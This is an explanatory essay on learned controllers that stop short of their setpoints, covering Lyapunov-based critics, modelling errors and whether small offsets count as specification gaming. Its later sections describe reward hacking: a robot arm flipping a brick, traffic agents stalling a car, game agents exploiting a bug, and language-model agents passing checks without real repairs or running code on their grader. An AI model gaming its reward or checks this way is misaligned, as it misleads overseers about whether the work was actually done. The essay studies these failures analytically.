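Massaroli and colleagues prove that the minima of the learned energy are stable resting points, wherever those minima are. If training puts one at 41 degrees when the target is 45, the theorem guarantees that a pendulum starting nearby will settle at 41. They also trained a version that receives the desired angle as an input, but its form doesn't force the minimum to be at that angle.

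To guarantee it, a designer has to build the target into the energy function. One possibility is

$$E(\theta) = (\theta-\theta^*)^2\,\bigl[\,5 + n(\theta)^2\,\bigr],$$

where $n$ is a neural network. Whatever its weights, the energy is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. With gravity cancelled, the control at the target is exactly $\sin\theta^*$. Training can then improve how the pendulum gets there without moving the target, although higher minima may still appear elsewhere, as they did for Sprangers and colleagues.

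### A critic that has to decrease

Energy is an example of a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is lowest at the target and decreases as the system moves towards it. Engineers use such functions to prove that a controller is stable. If the cost is zero only at the target, the optimal value function is also a Lyapunov function, because the remaining cost falls as the system incurs it. Training errors may prevent a learned critic from having this property.

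Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, make the critic keep this property. The designer has to supply a fallback controller that already brings the system to a goal region around the target. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It looks for new critic weights that fit the recorded costs. The critic's estimate for the current state and control must be lower than the last accepted estimate by at least a fixed amount $\nu$. It must also lie between two limits that grow with distance from the target, for example $C_1\lVert x\rVert^2$ and $C_2\lVert x\rVert^2$.
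2. If it finds such weights, it accepts them and bases the next control on the new critic.
3. If it doesn't, it keeps the old weights and uses the fallback controller.

By the theorem, if the fallback controller brings the system to the goal region from every starting state, so does CALF, even while it is learning. In the proof, accepted estimates can't be negative, and each is lower than the last by at least $\nu$, so the algorithm can accept only a finite number of updates. If the first estimate is 10 and $\nu$ is 0.01, the limit is 999. After the last update, only the fallback controller acts.

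The guarantee therefore comes from the fallback controller. If that controller is the spring of stiffness 10 without gravity cancellation, the pendulum ends up at 41.2 degrees under CALF as well. The theorem doesn't apply to a goal region that excludes this angle, because the fallback never reaches that region. Even when the fallback meets the theorem's conditions, the theorem guarantees only that the system will approach the goal region, not that it will settle at the exact target.

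CALF is model-free in that it chooses controls without using the equations of motion, though an engineer may need them to design its fallback controller. Osinenko and colleagues tested it on a simulated mobile robot against SARSA, an older algorithm that learns the value of each control from the controls it actually takes. Plain SARSA never reached the target area within a reasonable number of runs, though a modified version sometimes did. CALF did much better than both and improved on its fallback controller. Because SARSA had no fallback, CALF's improvement over its fallback is better evidence that learning helped than its improvement over SARSA.

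### When the physics is wrong or goes into the reward

All the methods that rely on equations are affected by errors in those equations, but only errors that change the holding control cause an offset. For example, the controller $u=-2.414\,x$ is optimal for $dx/dt = x+u$. If the real growth rate is 1.2 instead of 1, the system still settles at zero. If the growth rate is 1 but the real system also has a constant push of 0.1, it settles at 0.071. The HJB residual is zero in both cases, because the program calculates it from the assumed equation. Integral action can correct the offset.

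Energy shaping has the same weakness at any angle that needs a holding torque. If the controller's estimate of gravity is 10 percent too low, the pendulum aimed at 45 degrees rests 0.4 degrees short. Massaroli and colleagues warn that imperfect cancellation can also make the motion unstable. Their own controller doesn't cancel gravity, but it learns from the same equations, so a wrong mass could still shift its energy minimum.

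Contact forces are harder to handle because they change abruptly. Dry friction, for example, can hold a pendulum still even when the motor and gravity torques don't balance. The pendulum that Sprangers and colleagues used had dry friction of about 5 percent of the largest gravity torque. With that much friction, even if perfect gravity cancellation puts the energy minimum at the target, the pendulum can stick up to 0.3 degrees away with a stiffness of 10, and up to 2.7 degrees away with a stiffness of 1.

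Sprangers and colleagues included dry friction in their model, but their symmetrical cosine curves couldn't represent the uneven friction of the real device. They give this as one reason learning was slower and less consistent on the hardware than in simulation. An impact causes a similar problem. When a pendulum hits a stop, its speed reverses almost instantly, which the equation for free swinging doesn't allow. A network penalised for violating that equation would tend to smooth out the bounce, even if it is clear in the recorded data.

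It also matters whether the physics term goes into the critic's loss or into the reward. If the equations are right, the true value function already satisfies the HJB equation, so penalising the critic's residual doesn't change which policy is best. A physics term in the reward usually does. Suppose a designer wants the pendulum to rest at 45 degrees and adds a small penalty on its potential energy to encourage gentle movements:

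$$c = (\theta-\theta^*)^2 + 0.1\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

The resting point with the lowest cost is now 43 degrees, even though the cost has no effort penalty and the equations are exact. Adding the potential energy as a potential-based shaping term instead would leave the best policy unchanged.

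## When settling short of the target is specification gaming

If the designer wants 45 degrees but the cost function is lowest at 43, even a perfectly trained controller will miss the target. AI safety researchers call this kind of behaviour *specification gaming*, but they disagree about how broadly the term applies, and a small offset is a borderline case.

### What the terms mean

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (*Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

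Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. *Reward misspecification* means that the best policy under the written reward differs from what the designer wanted, whereas specification gaming is something the trained system does. A misspecified reward may do no harm if the system never learns to exploit the flaw, and a system trained on a correct reward can still behave badly if training fails.

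Many researchers use *reward hacking* as a synonym for specification gaming. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) does so and separates flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, such as simulator bugs, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes reward hacking more narrowly, as the abuse of loopholes, and compares it to immoral but legal conduct by companies. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, includes four mechanisms under the term: exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests, manipulating the environment in which a program runs, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. The survey warns against combining them into a single rate.

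### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proposed a formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

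This means the two rewards rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. Suppose a household robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally, but its written reward counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the written reward counts both the attic and the bedroom, there is no such reversal.

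The same test works for the one-dimensional plant from the cruise-control section, with $a=q=s=1$ and $\rho=0.1$:

| Resting point | Written cost per unit of time | Distance from setpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.909 | 0.0909 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The written cost is lower at 0.909, while the error is lower at 1. The written reward and the intended one are therefore hackable. (Skalse and colleagues consider only systems with finitely many states and controls. Rounding both to a fine grid gives such a system, and with a discount factor close enough to 1, the costs at rest outweigh the cost of getting there.)

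This standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the set contains every randomised policy, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same condition applies if the set is limited to policies that are nearly optimal for one of the rewards.

Limiting the controller to a small set of policies can avoid the problem. Suppose it can bring the plant to rest only at 0, 0.5 or 1, where the written costs are 1, 0.275 and 0.1 and the errors are 1, 0.5 and 0. Cost and error then rank the three policies the same way. If the controller can also choose at random, resting at 1 with a probability of 60 percent and at 0 otherwise, that policy has an average cost of 0.46 and an average error of 0.4. Its cost is higher than that of resting at 0.5 but its error is lower, so the rewards are hackable again.

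That reversal would hardly worry a designer, because training on the written cost has no reason to produce the randomised policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and point out that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting a reversal only if the intended values of the two policies differ by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 0.05, the policies in the table count as evidence of hacking, and with 0.1 they don't. (A controller resting at 0.82 also has a slightly lower written cost than one at the setpoint, so ruling out every reversal between resting points would take a tolerance of about 0.18.)

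Nearly every cost function with an effort penalty is hackable in the strict sense. Finding out whether a particular controller has gamed its reward requires looking at the policy it learned.

### A controller that fails on its own reward

The TD3 run that settled at 100 on the Industrial Benchmark had both a lower written reward and a larger error than a controller staying at the target of 70. The written reward and the intended result rank the two policies in the same order, so the failed run did not exploit a gap between them. It optimised the reward much less well than other runs did.

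The benchmark's default reward, which has no tracking term, is a better example of misspecification. Gu and colleagues replaced it because it encourages inaction, and the published equations support their reasoning. With the gain at 0 and wear at its upper bound, the default penalty is about 116 per step at an output of 50 and 133 at 70. The penalty is lowest at an output close to 50, where the task begins, so a controller that never moved the output would score better than one that reached the target.

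However, the default reward is misspecified only for Gu and colleagues' purpose, because the benchmark's original designers didn't intend a controller to reach 70. Checking whether a reward function is misspecified requires knowing what the designer wanted.

Gaming and failed optimisation can also occur together. A commenter on *Specification gaming* at the forum LessWrong asked why the robot arm hadn't placed the upside-down brick on top of the blue one, which would have raised the bottom face even higher. The commenter wondered whether flipping the brick was only a local extremum. If so, the arm exploited a flaw in its reward and still missed the highest score. Skalse and colleagues observe that some well-known examples of reward hacking aren't optimal for the written reward.

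### When changing the reward helps

If changing the reward removes the offset, that doesn't prove the old reward was misspecified. In the car-following experiment by Wang and colleagues, switching from squared to absolute error removed most of the offset. The squared cost was already lowest at the target, so the original reward was correct but hard to learn from.

*Physics-informed approach for exploratory Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equations via policy iterations* (2025) may contain a similar confusion. It compares a physics-informed method with the model-free algorithm SAC on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole, both subject to random disturbances. SAC tended to oscillate when the noise was strong, which the paper attributes to "reward shaping issues". But the physics-informed method, trained on the same reward, moved more smoothly and earned a higher score, so the reward favoured the smoother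 behaviour and SAC failed to find it. The shaping may have made the task harder for SAC to learn, but that is a different fault from rewarding oscillation.

### Is a small offset gaming?

The cruise-control robot is a case of specification gaming under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, which doesn't require a surprising trick or a large error. Its controller minimised the written cost, and the robot settled at 0.50 m/s instead of 0.6 m/s. A supporter of this broad usage could add that the designer has the same problem as in cases with a surprising trick or a large error, because better optimisation won't bring the robot to its reference speed and the cost function has to change.

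Researchers who reserve "specification gaming" for exploiting a flaw would object that the robot's designers included the effort penalty on purpose. The designers knew the penalty could lower the speed and described the resulting offset as intentional. On this view, the controller made an ordinary trade-off between two things its cost function measures. Calling that gaming would group it with flipping a brick to avoid stacking it, and would make the term less useful.

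The narrow usage is hard to apply in practice because it depends on why the designer included the effort weight. The robot would behave identically whether the designer wanted to limit effort or added the weight only for mathematical convenience.

Researchers can also look for evidence of a strategy in current AI agents. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tests agents on repair tasks and uses GPT-6 Astra as a judge to give each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score of at least 0.3 marks an *attempt*, a broad category that includes searching for solution files. A score of at least 0.85 marks an *exploit*, which typically means that the agent devised a way to pass the checks without making the intended repair, for example by restoring a service only temporarily. A *successful exploit* must also earn the award for the task. In an earlier version of one task, an agent ran its own code on the system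 that graded it.

The cruise controller provides no such evidence, because its policy is a straight line with two coefficients and contains no plan for a judge to read. The requirement that an exploit also succeed still applies, and it excludes the failed TD3 run.

Krakovna and colleagues place desirable and undesirable solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate them. For a setpoint controller, the designer can at least state a tolerance in advance. If the robot may run 20 percent slow, its offset is an accepted trade-off. If the limit is 1 percent, the cost function is misspecified, and the result can reasonably be called specification gaming in the broad sense. Even then, the narrower sense seems a poor fit, because the controller did not exploit anything the designer had overlooked.

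The word also matters less to someone developing algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues note that gaming is a good sign from this perspective, because the algorithm has found a way to achieve the stated objective. The cruise-control experiment was a success by that standard.

### The six cases

Only the cruise controller has an offset that its written cost fully explains. The fourth case takes two rows because its electrical and driving experiments differ:

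| Case | Where the written cost is lowest at rest | Intended result | Likely cause of the miss | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cruise-control robot | 0.50 m/s | Hold 0.6 m/s | Cost function: effort penalty and discounting | Whether the lower command saved energy |
| 2. Industrial Benchmark, failed TD3 run | About 69.5 | Hold 70 | Learning | Which part of training failed; how many runs failed |
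| 3. Flapping-wing drone, DDPG alone | At the target | Climb 1 metre and hover | Learning, for the lower average reward | Where the drones came to rest |
| 4a. Inverter and motor, DDPG without an integrator | At the target | Hold a voltage or current | Learning; on the inverter, perhaps also an unmeasured load | How much the unmeasured load contributed |
| 4b. Car following, DDPG with squared error | At the target | Keep a safe distance | Learning, with a weak signal near the target | What a constant disturbance would do |
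| 5. Chaotic flow, TD3 alone | At zero energy | Bring the flow to zero | Probably learning | Whether the energy had settled; the starting energy |
| 6. Pendulum, SAC under strong noise | Exact reward weights not given | Stabilise the pendulum | Learning, since another method earned more | How large the oscillations were |

Poletti and colleagues suggest adjusting the reward weights to correct the heavier drone's slight overshoot, but the cause of the overshoot remains unclear. Hovering at the target incurs no penalty under any weights, so changing them can't move the best resting point. It can change the best path during a flight of only 1.5 seconds, so the weights could explain the overshoot, but so could incomplete learning.

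Other experiments on the chaotic flow also suggest that TD3 has trouble optimising this kind of reward. In *HypEMBER*, TD3 earned the lowest reward of five methods, all trained to bring the flow to zero with limited effort. In *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations*, the best run of a standard TD3 implementation scored −130.15, while the best run of a modified version scored −108.36 over 100 test scenarios. Since the reward scores these policies differently, it can't explain the gap between them. However, these totals don't show where the flow came to rest.

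The pendulum's torque limit also restricts where it can come to rest. *Physics-Informed Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2025) describes a pendulum whose acceleration is $15\sin\theta + 3u$, with $\theta$ measured from upright and the torque $u$ limited to ±2. The motor can balance gravity only where $|\sin\theta| \le 0.4$, which is within about 24 degrees of upright or of hanging straight down. A failed controller could leave this pendulum hanging or swaying, but couldn't hold it still at 45 degrees.

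### Why more training can help or hurt

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments on misspecified rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or *proxies*, for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They also varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000.

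In five of the nine cases, better optimisation of the proxy lowered the true reward, abruptly in four of them. One traffic proxy rewarded high average speed, when the real goal was a short average commute. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, where it didn't slow the many cars already on the highway. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average commute time because the stopped car never arrived.

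The results varied with the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Example | Proxies that lowered the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong weights on the right quantities | Penalising lane changes too little | 1 of 4 |
| A different quantity in place of the intended one | Speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Measuring only part of the system | Monitoring speed only near the merge | 1 of 1 |

An excessive effort penalty resembles the first type, which did the least damage. Nine examples are too few for a general rule, and these counts don't include every harmful result. For example, Pan and colleagues list a Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement as harmless, but in another test, the true reward rose at first and then fell as training on that proxy continued.

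Some agents in Riverraid also stopped in the wrong place. Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. The agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they collected a high reward without flying anywhere. Exploiting this bug isn't an ordinary trade-off, so it counts as gaming even in the narrow sense.

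For the one-dimensional plant, whether more training reduces the error depends on where the policy's resting point starts. If training moves the resting point up from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.909, the written cost falls from 0.275 to 0.104 and then to 0.0909, and the error falls too. If training instead moves the resting point down from 1.2, it passes through the setpoint of 1, where the cost is 0.1. Further training lowers the cost to 0.0909 but brings back an error of 0.091, so stopping early would have given a better controller.

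The damage is limited, however. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a misspecified reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{true}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{spurious}},$$

and argues that optimising it amplifies the error. The paper gives an example from language-model training in which the true acceptance rate falls even though the reward had appeared predictive. Dividing the plant's written cost by 1.1 puts it in the same form, with a weight of $\alpha = 0.909$ on squared error and 0.091 on squared effort. The best resting point is then $\alpha s$, or 0.909, and no amount of optimisation pushes it any lower. In the traffic example, by contrast, the larger networks found a completely different policy.

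Recent papers differ on how generally stronger optimisation increases reward hacking. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) summarises the earlier literature as showing that reward hacking grows with stronger optimisation of an imperfect proxy. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a test in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 percent of the time. It calls this comparison suggestive but does not infer a general effect of scale from rates measured on different models. This caution seems justified, since four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no clear harm as the networks grew.

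When the learning is at fault, better optimisation reduces the offset until the system reaches the resting point with the highest reward as written. This may take a new starting point or a different algorithm, because an actor with no gradient to follow can stay where it is however long training continues. In *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026), one of five TD3 runs on a simulated rehabilitation robot had a tracking error of 48 mm, while the other four averaged about 11.5 mm. Repeating the training would probably have helped more than changing the reward.

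### What a flat reward curve leaves out

Designers often stop training when the reward curve levels off. A plateau means only that the score has stopped improving. A better score may still be possible, and the system may not have reached its target. The curve levels off for a perfectly optimised cruise controller, but it can also level off for an actor stuck at a local optimum.

Even the exact score may not reveal the offset. In the one-dimensional plant, the written cost is 0.1 per unit of time whether the system rests at the setpoint or at 0.818, because the cost is symmetric about its minimum at 0.909. A reward curve that settles at −0.1 could therefore come from a controller with no offset or from one that stops 18 percent short.

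The remedy is to record the intended result separately from the reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) did this by giving each of its test environments a performance function that the agent never sees. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without the true reward by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector they tested did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one task. Detection is easier in setpoint control because the offset can usually be measured directly.

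Recording the written cost and the offset at several points in training distinguishes the two faults. If the written cost falls while the offset grows, the cost function is rewarding the wrong resting point. If a run ends with a higher written cost and a larger offset than another run, its learning has failed.
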